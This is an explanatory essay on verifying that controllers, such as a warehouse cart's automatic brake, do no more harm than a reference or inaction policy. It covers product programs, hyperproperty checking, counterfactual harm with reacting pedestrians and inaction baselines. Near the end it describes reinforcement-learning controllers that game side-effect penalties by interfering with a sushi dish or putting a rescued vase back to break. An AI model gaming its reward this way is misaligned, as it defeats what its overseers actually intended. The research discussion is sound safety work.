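The search finds exactly one bad input, where P is false and F and N are both true. This input is a false alarm with a vehicle behind the cart. The counterexample pairs the run in which the cart brakes with the run in which it coasts.

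To check the stronger claim that nobody is worse off, the verifier gives each person a separate counter. The driver's counter also rises to 3 whenever a person is in front and a vehicle is behind. The stronger claim therefore fails in three of the eight circumstances, while the claim about total cost fails in one.

A designer might respond to these counterexamples by adding a rear sensor and never letting the cart brake with a vehicle close behind. The new controller passes both checks, because it never does anyone more harm than coasting would. But it hits the pedestrian whenever there is also a vehicle close behind, which happens on 2% of runs. This makes the cart more dangerous on average, with an expected harm of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, compared with 0.114 for the original controller.

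### Keeping the product finite

The product of two systems with 1,000 states each can have up to a million pairs of states, and each pair can occur with many values of the counter. Clarkson and colleagues show that the memory needed for checking grows only logarithmically with the size of the system if all the quantifiers are the same kind. If a formula mixes "for all" with "for some", the problem is PSPACE-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large systems. Their prototype took about 10 seconds or less on models with up to 10 states, but it did not scale to models with up to 1,000. They meant it as a proof of concept and expected other search techniques to scale better.

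The counter D also needs a limit. In the cart example, D changes by between −10 and +3 on each step, so after 100 steps it is between −1,000 and 300. That gives up to 1,301 values for every pair of states. If runs have no fixed length, D could fall without limit and the product would be infinite.

One solution is to stop D from falling below a floor, such as −20. D needs no ceiling, because the search ends as soon as D is above zero. A counter with a floor is never lower than the true difference, so if it stays at or below zero, the true difference does too. But it can produce false alarms, because the floor discards part of the controller's earlier advantage. The verifier should therefore recompute the exact costs along any counterexample.

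An accumulating counter also lets a controller offset later harm against earlier benefit. If the cart spares one pedestrian, D falls to −10. The cart can then injure a driver in each of three false alarms, and D is still negative, at −1. A verifier who finds this unacceptable can compare harm at each step separately or keep one counter per person.

### Comparing the right moments

The product requires more care when the two systems move at different speeds. Suppose the aisle has two crossings and braking delays the cart by one step. People step out when a cart reaches their crossing, so anyone who meets the controlled cart at the second crossing would also have met the coasting cart there. Suppose also that noise never occurs while a vehicle is close behind, which rules out the earlier counterexample. The controller then does no more harm than coasting at either crossing.

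A lockstep product, which always moves both carts at once, nevertheless reports a violation:

| Step | Inputs | Controlled cart | Coasting cart | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | noise only | brakes at the first crossing, cost 0 | passes the first crossing, cost 0 | 0 |
| 2 | none | waits | passes the second crossing, cost 0 | 0 |
| 3 | person in front, vehicle behind | brakes at the second crossing, cost 3 | has left the aisle, cost 0 | +3 |

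This counterexample is false. The second crossing is empty for the coasting cart only because the cart gets there at step 2, when the product supplies no person. By assumption, the same person would have stepped out in front of the coasting cart, at a cost of 10.

We repair the product by holding the coasting cart still while the controlled cart waits. Both carts then reach the second crossing together and receive the same inputs, and D becomes 3 − 10 = −7. Choosing which moments of two runs to compare is called alignment. *Property Directed Self Composition* (Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2019) describes an alignment by a function that takes the current states of all the copies and returns the copies that move next. For the carts, the function returns only the controlled cart while it is waiting, and both carts otherwise. We can get the same effect in HyperLTL by letting each system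 pause and comparing only the pairs of runs that pause in the right places.

The right alignment depends on the facts. If people crossed the aisle at fixed times, whatever the cart did, the coasting cart would have gone past before the person arrived. The lockstep product would then be correct, and the delay would have led to the driver's injury.

### Programs with too many states to list

A model checker can list every state of the cart, but the variables in control software have too many possible values to list. Verifiers can instead look for an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every step, and implies the requirement. For a product, a suitable invariant might be that the controller's total harm so far is at most the reference's.

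The simplest way to build a product of programs is self-composition, which renames all the variables in a copy of the program and runs the copy after the original. An ordinary verification tool can then check the combined program. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) used this method in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* to prove that a program's public outputs do not depend on its secret inputs. *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification* (Cheng and Farzan, 2025) describes it as the first way of verifying k-safety requirements for k above 1. Self-composition makes the product trivial to construct but can make the proof very hard.

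Farzan and Vandikas (2019), in *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification*, illustrate the difficulty with a program that multiplies two numbers by repeated addition. Proving that (a + b) × c equals a × c + b × c requires comparing three runs of the program. If the runs follow one another, the proof has to state that the first run's result is exactly (a + b) × c when it finishes. This statement multiplies variables together, and automatic solvers often can't handle the invariants that such proofs need. If the first run instead advances alongside the second, and then alongside the third, the first total equals the sum of the other two throughout both loops, which is much easier to handle.

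The same advantage applies to harm. If the controller and the reference policy run side by side with their steps well aligned, a verifier may not need a formula for the total harm of either. It can be enough to show that no step pushes the controller's accumulated harm above the reference policy's.

*Relational Verification Using Product Programs* (Barthe, Crespo and Kunz, 2011) made products more flexible. As Cheng and Farzan describe it, the method can merge some parts of two programs in lockstep and let other parts run separately. Standard tools can verify the merged program, but someone still has to find a good way to merge the two. Shemer and colleagues say earlier methods of this kind fixed the alignment in advance, using similarities in the program text.

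Their own method chooses the alignment automatically. The user supplies a list of basic facts the proof may use, such as "the two counters are equal". The tool then searches for an alignment and an inductive invariant together, and either finds them or proves that no combination of the supplied facts will work. Trying every alignment would take doubly exponential time in the number of facts, but combining the two searches reduces this to a single exponential.

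One of their examples is a program that inserts a secret number into a sorted list. A first loop counts up to the right position, and a second loop keeps counting to the end so that the final count doesn't reveal where the number went. When two copies run in lockstep, one may leave the first loop while the other is still in it. The counts then differ by one, which the supplied facts can't express. The tool finds an alignment in which the copy that leaves the first loop moves to the second by itself, and then both copies count together. Their counts are always equal, which makes the proof easy.

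Farzan and Vandikas also automate the search for an alignment and a proof, and their method handles the multiplication example without help. It searches a possibly infinite family of alignments at once. If a candidate proof doesn't cover any of them, the method collects runs that the proof misses and uses them to improve the proof.

Programs that call themselves cause an additional problem because each one keeps its unfinished calls on a stack. A product that interleaves two of them freely would need two stacks, but standard tools for recursive programs handle only one. Cheng and Farzan therefore allow only interleavings in which the calls and returns of both programs nest properly, so one stack is enough.

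In a tool called Hyre, the user chooses the alignment. One example is a program that divides n by d by repeatedly subtracting d. To prove that a larger n never gives a smaller result, the user asks for a lockstep product. To prove that doubling n at least doubles the result, the user asks for a product in which one copy makes two calls for every call of the other. Hyre then builds the product and turns the problem into a standard verification task. Nearly all of the 103 test problems became solvable with products of this kind. Hyre relies on the user because searching automatically for an alignment takes a great deal of computation, even for programs without recursion. The person who specifies a comparison of two controllers may well know the right alignment already, for example that one updates twice as often as the other.

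Many of these examples compare copies of the same program, but a controller and its reference may have little code in common. *Proving Hypersafety Compositionally* (D'Osualdo, Farzan and Dreyer, 2022) covers runs of different programs and shows that alignment alone isn't always enough. Suppose swapping an operation's two inputs doesn't change its result. One program applies the operation to a and b once and uses the result twice. Another applies it twice, the second time with a and b swapped, and uses both results. The two programs agree, but the second makes an extra call, which has no partner in the first under any alignment. The paper's logic relates the first program's single call to each of the second program's calls in separate proofs, then combines those proofs.

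Merging two programs into one also causes practical trouble with memory. Blatter, Kosmatov and colleagues (2022) describe the problem for C programs in *Certified Verification of Relational Properties*. A variable in C can hold the address of another variable, so the user has to state that neither program can change the other's memory, and this can be hard to specify for real software. Blatter and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the programs separate and generating logical conditions from each one with its own memory. They used a proof assistant to check that their method is sound.

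### Two cars that reach the same place at different times

Software moves in steps, but a car's speed and position change continuously. Differential dynamic logic, developed by the computer scientist André Platzer, is a system for proving facts about machines that combine digital control with continuous motion. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues, 2019) extends it to comparisons between two such machines, with case studies drawn from work with an industrial partner. One goal is to prove that braking earlier in an emergency leads to a lower collision speed. Collision speed is much more closely related to harm than secret inputs and public outputs are, since faster collisions tend to cause worse injuries.

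Their main example has two cars that start at rest, each one unit of distance from a wall. The first accelerates at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of 2. The second car hits the wall faster, but its higher acceleration alone doesn't prove this, because it reaches the wall at time 1 and the first car at time √2, which gives the first car longer to build up speed. Solving the equations of motion proves it by giving collision speeds of √2 for the first car and 2 for the second. For more complicated motion, there is often no exact solution that can be written down.

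Kolčák and colleagues instead compare the cars at equal positions by rescaling time for one of them. Suppose the cars have speeds v₁ and v₂ and accelerations a₁ and a₂. If we multiply every rate of change for the second car by v₁/v₂, its position changes at the rate v₂ × v₁/v₂ = v₁, the same as the first car's. Cars that start at the same position then stay side by side, and the proof can treat them as one system. This aligns the two systems by position, as the warehouse example aligned them by crossings.

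What remains is to find an invariant for the combined system. For constant accelerations and starting speeds u₁ and u₂, they use

a₁ × (v₂² − u₂²) = a₂ × (v₁² − u₁²)

A computer search produced this equation, and they say they have no intuitive explanation for it. But it follows from the school formula v² = u² + 2ax, where x is the distance covered. Since x is the same for both cars, both sides equal 2a₁a₂x. The equation implies that if one car starts at least as fast as the other and accelerates at least as quickly, it is never slower at the same position.

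The same reasoning works for brakes. Suppose two cars approach a person 2 metres away at 3 metres per second, and both can brake at 2 metres per second squared. One brakes at once and the other after 1 metre. Over the first metre, the early car's squared speed falls from 9 to 5 while the late car's stays at 9. Over the second metre, both squared speeds fall by 4. The early car hits the person at 1 metre per second and the late car at √5, or about 2.2. At every position, the early car is no faster than the late one.

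The method can also compare motions without using their exact solutions. In another case study, two objects slow down under different kinds of friction, and the exact solutions involve exponentials and logarithms. KeYmaera X, the proof tool that Kolčák and colleagues extended, can't express these functions, but after the time stretch it can still prove which object is faster at a given position.

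If engineers can prove that raising a parameter always makes a car less safe, they only have to test the highest value. In a third case study, Kolčák and colleagues compare a car that accelerates less above a certain speed with a simpler model without that reduction. They prove that the simpler model is at least as fast at every position, so its speed is an upper limit for the first car's.

Matching by position works only while both cars keep moving forward, because the method divides by the speed of one of them. A car that brakes in time never reaches the person, so there is no collision speed to compare, and the verifier has to treat that case separately. The method also suits a wall better than a pedestrian, because a pedestrian who sees one car brake early may step back or keep walking, and then the two cars no longer face an obstacle in the same place.

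## What must stay the same in both runs when the environment reacts?

A wall stays where it is, but people react to what a controller does. A pedestrian who sees a cart slow down may take it as an invitation to cross, and the cart's braking has then changed its own later inputs. The reference policy, which would not have braked, would have received different ones. "The same circumstances" therefore can't simply mean the same inputs. A verifier can hold any of three things fixed:

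- the recorded inputs, so the pedestrian does exactly what they did before;
- the response rule, which gives the probability of each reaction to each behaviour of the cart;
- the background variables behind the rule, which determine how this particular pedestrian would react.

### A pedestrian who steps out because the cart slows

Suppose noise sets off the cart's alarm while a vehicle is close behind. The cart brakes and injures the driver behind, a harm of 3. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb sees the cart slowing and steps out. The cart is already slow enough to stop in time, so the pedestrian is unhurt. The pedestrian would not have stepped out if the cart had kept its speed.

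If the verifier replays the recorded inputs to a coasting cart, the pedestrian steps out and the cart hits them, causing a harm of 10. Braking then appears to reduce harm by 7. In fact, if the cart had coasted, the pedestrian would have stayed on the kerb and nobody would have been harmed, so braking increased harm by 3.

Applying the response rule gives the right answer here because the rule is deterministic, but real pedestrians vary in how they respond. Suppose half of those waiting step out when the cart slows, and a tenth step out when it coasts. If a pedestrian stepped out when the cart slowed, we still need to know whether that same pedestrian would have stepped out if it had coasted.

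A verifier who applies the rule afresh gets a probability of 0.1, but this ignores the record, in which the pedestrian was evidently willing to step out. If everyone who would step in front of a coasting cart would also step in front of a slowing one, then the 10% of pedestrians who would step out in the first case are all among the 50% who would in the second, and the probability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

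| Held fixed | Probability that the pedestrian steps out if the cart coasts | Expected cost of coasting | Harm of braking | Benefit of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs | 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Response rule only | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Response rule and background variables | 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Only the last row matches the counterfactual definition of harm, which begins by inferring the background variables from the record. But keeping the response rule the same is enough for averages. A coasting cart hits one in ten of all waiting pedestrians, regardless of how their reactions to the two carts are related. Replay gets even the average wrong, because it has the coasting cart hit everyone who stepped out for the slowing one, which is half of all waiting pedestrians.

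*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) builds this distinction into a logic for verification. A user can ask how likely a robot is to reach its goal safely if its policy changes now, or how likely it would have been if the policy had changed five steps ago in the run just observed. Both answers use the same response rule, but only the answer about the past keeps the chance factors behind the observed steps. Ordinary simulation can't easily provide that answer if the observed run was rare, because fresh simulations of the other policy will hardly ever recreate its circumstances. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) had already evaluated new policies on logged episodes by keeping the chance factors of those episodes fixed.

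An MDP contains the figures 0.5 and 0.1 but doesn't specify how the two groups of pedestrians overlap. Kazemi and Paoletti address this by assuming a property called counterfactual stability, which the figure of 0.2 relies on. Under this property, an observed outcome stays the same under a different action unless that action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. Coasting makes stepping out less likely, so a pedestrian who stays put for a slowing cart must also stay put for a coasting one.

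Other assumptions fit the same figures. Perhaps some people distrust a cart that slows for no reason and step out only in front of one that keeps a steady speed. If everyone in that tenth is like that, the probability is 0 and braking did a harm of 3. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) computes the tightest possible bounds across all causal models that fit an MDP. For this pedestrian, the probability is between 0 and 0.2, so the harm is between 2.4 and 3. A later paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), also allows for uncertainty about the MDP's probabilities.

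### What replay does to traffic tests

Simulators that rebuild real traffic scenes mostly replay the recorded vehicles, which can badly distort the results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, tested four driving programs in the same scenes with two kinds of traffic, one in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and one in which they braked when something blocked their path. Over 656 paired episodes, the number with a collision that was not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replay to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of these replay collisions were rear-end crashes, typically because the tested car slowed down and the replayed vehicle behind drove into it. Collisions that were the tested car's fault did not change significantly.

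Replay can therefore err in either direction. It made the cart's braking look better than it was by sending a pedestrian in front of the coasting cart. In replayed traffic, the drivers behind never respond to braking, so replay would greatly overestimate the harm an automatic brake does to them.

The quality of reactive traffic depends on its response rule. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few simpler simulated vehicles, about half the episodes switched from collision to no collision or the reverse. The replacement also changed traffic density, so the response rule may explain only part of the difference. Their simulated pedestrians, much like the pedestrian at the kerb, stepped out earlier in 92% of cases when the tested car yielded. But the recorded data contained few examples of yielding, so the researchers had to assume how strongly it affects people. They have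 not tested whether the reactive traffic matches real driving.

Matching recorded traffic closely doesn't guarantee realistic reactions. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) finds that all the learned traffic models it compares avoid many of the collisions that replaying the recording produces when the tested car departs from it. But some models that reproduced the recordings more accurately were slightly worse at reacting.

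Replay is still useful for some purposes. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving program with rewards based on what an expert driver did in the recording. If the other vehicles reacted to the program, the expert's route might no longer suit the traffic, so the paper keeps the traffic fixed. Fixed traffic is reasonable for training a program to imitate an expert, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the other road users.

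Replay is also correct for anything the controller can't influence, such as the sensor noise in the original cart example. As Kazemi and Paoletti note, a variable that doesn't depend on the changed action keeps its recorded value in the counterfactual run.

A product system, which runs the controller and the reference side by side, needs a separate copy of the pedestrian for each side. The copies share their background variables but may act differently. If the verifier instead requires equal inputs at every step, the check excludes every pair of runs in which the copies act differently, and so misses any harm that results.

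### When the model leaves choices open

Suppose nobody knows how often waiting pedestrians step out, so the model allows them to step out or stay put without assigning probabilities. Noise again makes the controlled cart brake with a vehicle close behind, which causes a harm of 3 whatever the pedestrian does. Coasting causes a harm of 10 if the pedestrian steps out and none if they don't.

The "for all" version of the harm claim requires every run of the controller to cause no more harm than any run of the reference. A verifier that proved this would not need to know which reactions in the two runs correspond. The cart fails this test because a harm of 3 is more than a harm of 0. But coasting fails even when compared with itself, because the pedestrian may step out in one run and stay put in the other, so the test is too strong for most purposes.

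The weaker claim, with "for some", requires only that the reference could have done as badly. Coasting satisfies it when compared with itself, and so does the cart, because coasting might have done a harm of 10. A proof of this claim guarantees that the controller's worst case is no worse than the reference's, but it guarantees little about any particular pedestrian. If the pedestrian would have stayed on the kerb, the claim is still true even though braking did a harm of 3.

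*Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) turns the weaker claim into a game. One player builds a run of the controller step by step. The other answers each step by extending a run of the reference, and wins if the two runs together satisfy the requirement. If the second player has a strategy that always wins, the claim is true. The claim can also be true when no such strategy exists, because the second player has to choose without knowing the first player's later steps.

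For example, suppose the reference is a driver who may take either side of the aisle. After the driver chooses, a person steps out on one side. If the driver chose that side, the driver hits the person, a harm of 10. Otherwise nobody is hurt. The controlled cart always stops for the person but injures the driver behind, a harm of 3. The weaker claim is true, because for every run of the controller there is a worse run of the reference, in which the driver chose the person's side. But the second player loses the game, because they must pick a side first and the opponent can then put the person on the other one.

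Security researchers treat this as a defect of the game and repair it with prophecy variables, which give the second player information about the future. Here, one prediction of which side the person will appear on is enough for the second player to win. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) proves that for any finite system and any claim of this form, a finite set of yes-or-no predictions lets the second player win exactly when the claim is true. The paper's tool constructs the predictions automatically, but so far it handles only small systems.

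For claims about harm, the lack of foresight may be an advantage. With a prophecy variable, the cart passes because it is compared with a driver who reliably picks the side where someone is about to appear, which no real driver does. Winning without a prophecy variable shows that a single rule for the reference's choices, based only on the past, would do at least as much harm as the controller on every run. The test is still lenient if the reference is very permissive.

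The game can also be solved in polynomial time, while the exact method has to construct a complement of the system, which can be exponentially larger. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) adds that a winning strategy can serve as a certificate that others can easily check.

They also warn that the simple game can give false proofs of more complicated claims. Suppose the claim is that for every run of the controller, the reference could have made choices that do at least as badly however pedestrians react. In a step-by-step game, the player choosing for the reference sees those reactions as they happen and can adapt to them, which the claim doesn't allow. Beutner and Finkbeiner solve this by restricting what each player can see. *Prophecies all the Way* (2025) adds predictions to such a game to make it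 exact.

The counterfactual claim is about the same pedestrian in both runs, and none of these claims quite matches it. A verifier can get closer without any probabilities by treating the pedestrian's plan as a background variable. A plan specifies what the pedestrian does if the cart slows and what they do if it coasts, so there are four plans. Under every plan, the controller must do no more harm than the reference. Coasting now passes when compared with itself, because the same plan always leads to the same behaviour. Braking on a false alarm still fails under the two plans in which the pedestrian stays put if the cart coasts. If the verifier has good reason to think that nobody follows a certain plan, they can exclude it.

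### Harm that someone else would have done anyway

Counting other people's reactions can also excuse a controller too easily. In an example that Richens and colleagues analyse, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob ends up without his clubs either way, so by the basic counterfactual definition Alice did him no harm. Most people would say she did, and this conflict is known as the problem of preemption.

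It can arise with machines too. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that can't tell a refugee camp from a nearby camp of rebels, who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs one of the camps, which turns out to be the refugees'. The rebels would have killed them anyway, but it seems clear that the drone harmed them.

Richens and colleagues handle preemption with path-specific harm. The modeller chooses which influences in the causal model to block. The verifier then reruns the case with the reference action, but a variable at the end of a blocked influence responds as if the original action had been taken. In the golf clubs example, the modeller blocks the influence of Alice's theft on Eve. Eve doesn't steal in the real run, so she doesn't steal in the rerun either, and Bob keeps his clubs. Alice's theft therefore counts as a harm of 1.

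Blocking this influence isn't always right, as two further cases show:

- Bob has $2. Alice steals $1, and the commotion stops Eve from stealing both dollars.
- Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but she can shoot Bob, and he dies painlessly.

The two cases have the same causal model. Bob's utility is 2 if nobody does anything to him, 1 if Alice acts, and 0 if Eve does.

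| Case | Bob's actual utility | If Alice had not acted and Eve reacts | If Alice had not acted and Eve is frozen | Harm if Eve reacts | Harm if Eve is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf clubs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stolen dollar | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Painless death | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Intuitively, Alice harmed Bob by stealing his dollar but not by firing the shot that spared him the torture. Because the two cases have identical equations, no formula that uses only the equations and utilities can give both answers. Richens and colleagues conclude that the cases involve two different questions about harm. They hold Eve's action fixed for the theft but let her react for the shooting, because preventing the torture was Alice's whole reason for shooting. That reason isn't in the causal model, so the person who asks the question has to supply it.

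The actual-cause definition of Beckers and colleagues allows any set of actual facts to stay fixed, so no one has to choose influences. If we hold fixed that Eve didn't steal the clubs, Alice's theft is a cause of Bob's loss, and she harmed him if keeping the clubs is the default. Stealing the clubs is also strict harm, because Bob would have been no worse off without the theft. Stealing the dollar and shooting Bob are harm but not strict harm, because he would have been worse off without them.

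This definition can distinguish the theft of the dollar from the shooting only if each has a different default utility, which Beckers and colleagues allow. In one of their examples, a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. They consider it defensible to take drowning as the default, in which case the rescuer did no harm. If we likewise take death by torture as Bob's default, the shot did him no harm, while the thief can still be judged against a default of $2. A modeller can therefore tailor the result by choosing defaults, much as by choosing causal paths, so both definitions still require a judgement about the particular case.

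Replaying recorded inputs is a kind of path-specific comparison in which the verifier blocks all of the controller's influence on other people. Freezing Eve's behaviour in the golf club example stops Alice from using another thief as an excuse, but freezing the pedestrian's behaviour at the kerb produces an accident that wouldn't really happen. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the verifier needs a reason for ignoring a reaction. The reason is clear in Richens and colleagues' example of a badly designed drug trial, in which the patients who don't get the drug receive extra care. To find out how good the drug itself is, one should ignore the effect of the choice of treatment on the extra care.

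Separating the reactions is harder over several steps. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) study an AI that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can overrule it. They want to know how much of a suggestion's effect comes from the clinician's response. Suppose the clinician ignores the suggestions and takes over whenever the patient is in a critical state. A different suggestion might still have changed the patient's state, and therefore the clinician's later decisions. But the natural path-specific calculation always gives zero, because it blocks the suggestion's direct effect on the patient.

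Triantafyllou and colleagues instead imagine a run in which the AI makes a different suggestion and everyone reacts. They combine the clinician's actions from that run with the AI's actions from the real one and work out what would have happened to the patient. They suggest that harm done through other agents could be defined the same way. A follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), proves a formula relating an action's total effect to its effects through other agents' actions and through changes in the state.

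The specification of a controller has to list the other agents and state which of their reactions count. Suppose a cart with a broken alarm hits a pedestrian, causing a harm of 10. The reference is a cart that always brakes, but if the cart had braked, a forklift would have hit the same pedestrian a moment later. If the forklift's reaction counts, the product needs a separate forklift on each side, and the cart passes the check because the difference in harm is 10 − 10 = 0. If the reaction doesn't count, the forklift on the reference side copies the one on the controller's side, which hit nobody, and the cart fails because the difference is 10 − 0 = 10.

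## What does inaction mean for a system that must always output something?

The cart has an obvious inaction policy because its brake is normally off, so doing nothing means coasting. Many controllers don't have one. A ventilator sets an air pressure at every moment, and setting it to zero is as much an action as setting it to any other value. To compare a ventilator's controller with inaction, a verifier has to decide what the inaction policy outputs and at which step it takes over from the controller.

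### What a device does when it does nothing

Inaction has at least six possible meanings, which differ from device to device.

| Meaning of inaction | Cart's brake | Ventilator | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output zero | The cart coasts | No air flows in | The heating is off |
| Hold the last output | The brake stays on or off, as it was | The pressure stays where it was, so breathing stops | The heating stays on or off, as it was |
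| Switch the device off | The brake opens or clamps, depending on its design | The patient has to breathe unaided | The heating usually stops |
| Hand over | A remote operator takes control | A nurse squeezes a bag by hand | Somebody works the heating by hand |
| Never install it | The warehouse runs without automatic brakes | The patient gets another treatment, or none | The house has a simpler heating system |
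| Delete some actions | The cart misses some of its braking | The patient misses some breaths | The heating misses some changes |

The definition of inaction can determine whether an output counts as harmful. Suppose the cart has stopped for someone who has fallen over in the aisle. At the next step, a software fault makes the controller release the brake, and the cart rolls into the person, a cost of 10. If inaction means an output of zero, the inaction policy would have released the brake too, so the controller's output did no harm. If inaction means holding the last output, the brake would have stayed on, so the controller's output did a harm of 10. Holding the last output isn't always safer, though. A ventilator that holds its pressure in the middle of a breath keeps the patient's lungs inflated instead of letting them exhale.

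If inaction means switching the device off, its effect depends on the brake, because some brakes need power to clamp and others need power to stay open. If the cart's brake clamps without power, the inaction policy always brakes. The controller then never makes anyone worse off than inaction would, because it brakes whenever a person is in front and otherwise brakes no more than the inaction policy does. Compared with coasting, the same controller harms drivers behind it.

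Handing control to a person makes the result depend on how quickly they can respond. Bob's car steered into a fence 8 seconds before it would have hit a stationary car. If Bob needed 10 seconds to take over, handing him the wheel at that point would have had the same effect as doing nothing.

Never having installed the device is a bigger change than switching it off, because people would have arranged things differently from the start. A warehouse that never had automatic brakes might have slower carts, or workers who keep out of the aisles. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) therefore give the world without an AI agent its own transition probabilities, rather than treating the agent's absence as one of its actions. They count the agent as detrimental if its expected value is lower than that world's.

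Their example is a grid of 48 by 48 squares, where some squares are better for people than others. Without the agent, people gradually move the state of the world towards the best square. The expected value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from how good the state already is and 3.7 from the improvements people would make. Once deployed, the agent alone decides where the state moves. An agent that always chooses "stay", the equivalent of outputting zero, therefore gets only 4.1, which leaves people much worse off than if nobody had deployed it.

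### Deleting actions from a plan

The last row of the table comes from research on automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions in advance. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, define a do-no-harm check for such plans:

1. Run the plan and list every harmful fact that is true at the end.
2. Replace some of the actions with an empty action, which changes nothing, and run the plan again. Outside events still happen at their usual times, and the run skips any action that has become impossible.
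3. Repeat this for every possible selection of actions. If a harmful fact from the list is ever absent at the end, the plan fails.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. The plan "pull the lever" fails the check, because without the pull that one person would be alive. The empty plan always passes, whatever happens as a result, because it has no actions to delete.

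Deleting the actions one at a time can miss the harm they cause. Suppose the cart brakes at two successive steps, and either braking alone would make the vehicle behind run into it. If we delete only one, the driver is still hurt, so we have to delete both to show that the braking caused the injury.

Complete inaction is one of the selections, so a plan that passes the deletion check causes no harmful fact that complete inaction would have avoided. But a plan can fail the check even if it does no harm compared with complete inaction. Suppose a coasting cart would hit a pedestrian, and the controller brakes but releases the brake too early and hits the pedestrian anyway. The controller did no harm compared with coasting. But if the brake stays on until something releases it, deleting only the release would save the pedestrian, so the plan fails the check.

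The result still depends on how the modeller describes the device. In that example, deleting an action means holding the last setting. If the brake needed a new command at every step, deleting a command would mean releasing the brake. The check also misses harm that the plan repairs before it ends, unless the modeller adds a fact that stays true once the harm has happened.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the check is co-NP-complete. A failure is quick to confirm once the right actions to delete are known, but a plan with n actions has 2^n possible selections of actions to delete, and the search probably has to grow exponentially in the worst case. In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) built the check into a planning program. The program stores the state that each partial plan reaches, so when it adds an action, it advances every stored state by one step instead of replaying the plans from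 the beginning. This saves a lot of work, but the number of stored states can still double with every action.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, use a rule that takes much less computation, because one pass through the plan is enough to check it. A plan causes a harm if the harm is true at the end and some action in the plan had it as a direct effect. This rule misses harm that comes about through an outside event. In the trolley model of Lindner and colleagues, pulling the lever only changes the track, and the trolley's own movement then kills the person, so the rule would not count the pull as causing the death. Krarup and colleagues avoid this by modelling the death as a direct effect of pulling the lever. The deletion check suits a controller better, because a controller nearly always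 does harm through something else that moves, such as the vehicle behind.

### When inaction begins

A verifier also has to choose the moment at which the inaction policy takes over. Most of what researchers know about this choice comes from work on side effects in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward is only for carrying a box across a room, the controller may learn to knock over a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper they revised in 2019, subtract a penalty for such changes, so that the controller receives

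task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

at each step. The baseline state is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Let S(t, k) be the state at step t if the controller acts until step k and the inaction policy then takes over. The actual state is S(t, t), and the three usual baselines are as follows.

| Baseline | State for comparison | What it represents |
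|---|---|---|
| Starting state | S(0, 0) | Nothing has changed since the start |
| Inaction | S(t, 0) | The controller never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | S(t, t − 1) | The controller did nothing in place of its last action |

The starting-state baseline attributes every change to the controller, which can reward interference. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so a controller with this baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, even though its task doesn't involve the meal. A harm verifier with the same baseline would attribute everything that gets worse after a patient is connected to a ventilator to the ventilator, including the effects of the disease.

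The inaction baseline avoids this, because the customer eats the sushi in the comparison too. But it can reward offsetting, in which the controller undoes its own good work. In another example, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the controller gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the comparison, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline and adds to the penalty at every step. After collecting the reward, the controller can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

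A harm verifier wouldn't penalise the rescue, because it counts only changes for the worse. But it would still miss the harm when the cart stops for the fallen person and then rolls into them. A cart that had coasted from the beginning would have hit the same person, so the difference in cost is 10 − 10 = 0, and the verifier reports no harm.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back is penalized as a new change. For the cart, the stepwise comparison starts with the brake already on. It detects the harm if inaction means holding the last output, but not if inaction means an output of zero, because then inaction also releases the brake.

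The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the controller puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the controller acts, the vase is intact, as it would have been had the controller done nothing. When the vase breaks, it has been on the belt since before the controller's most recent action, so skipping that action would not have saved it. The comparison therefore shows no damage at any step.

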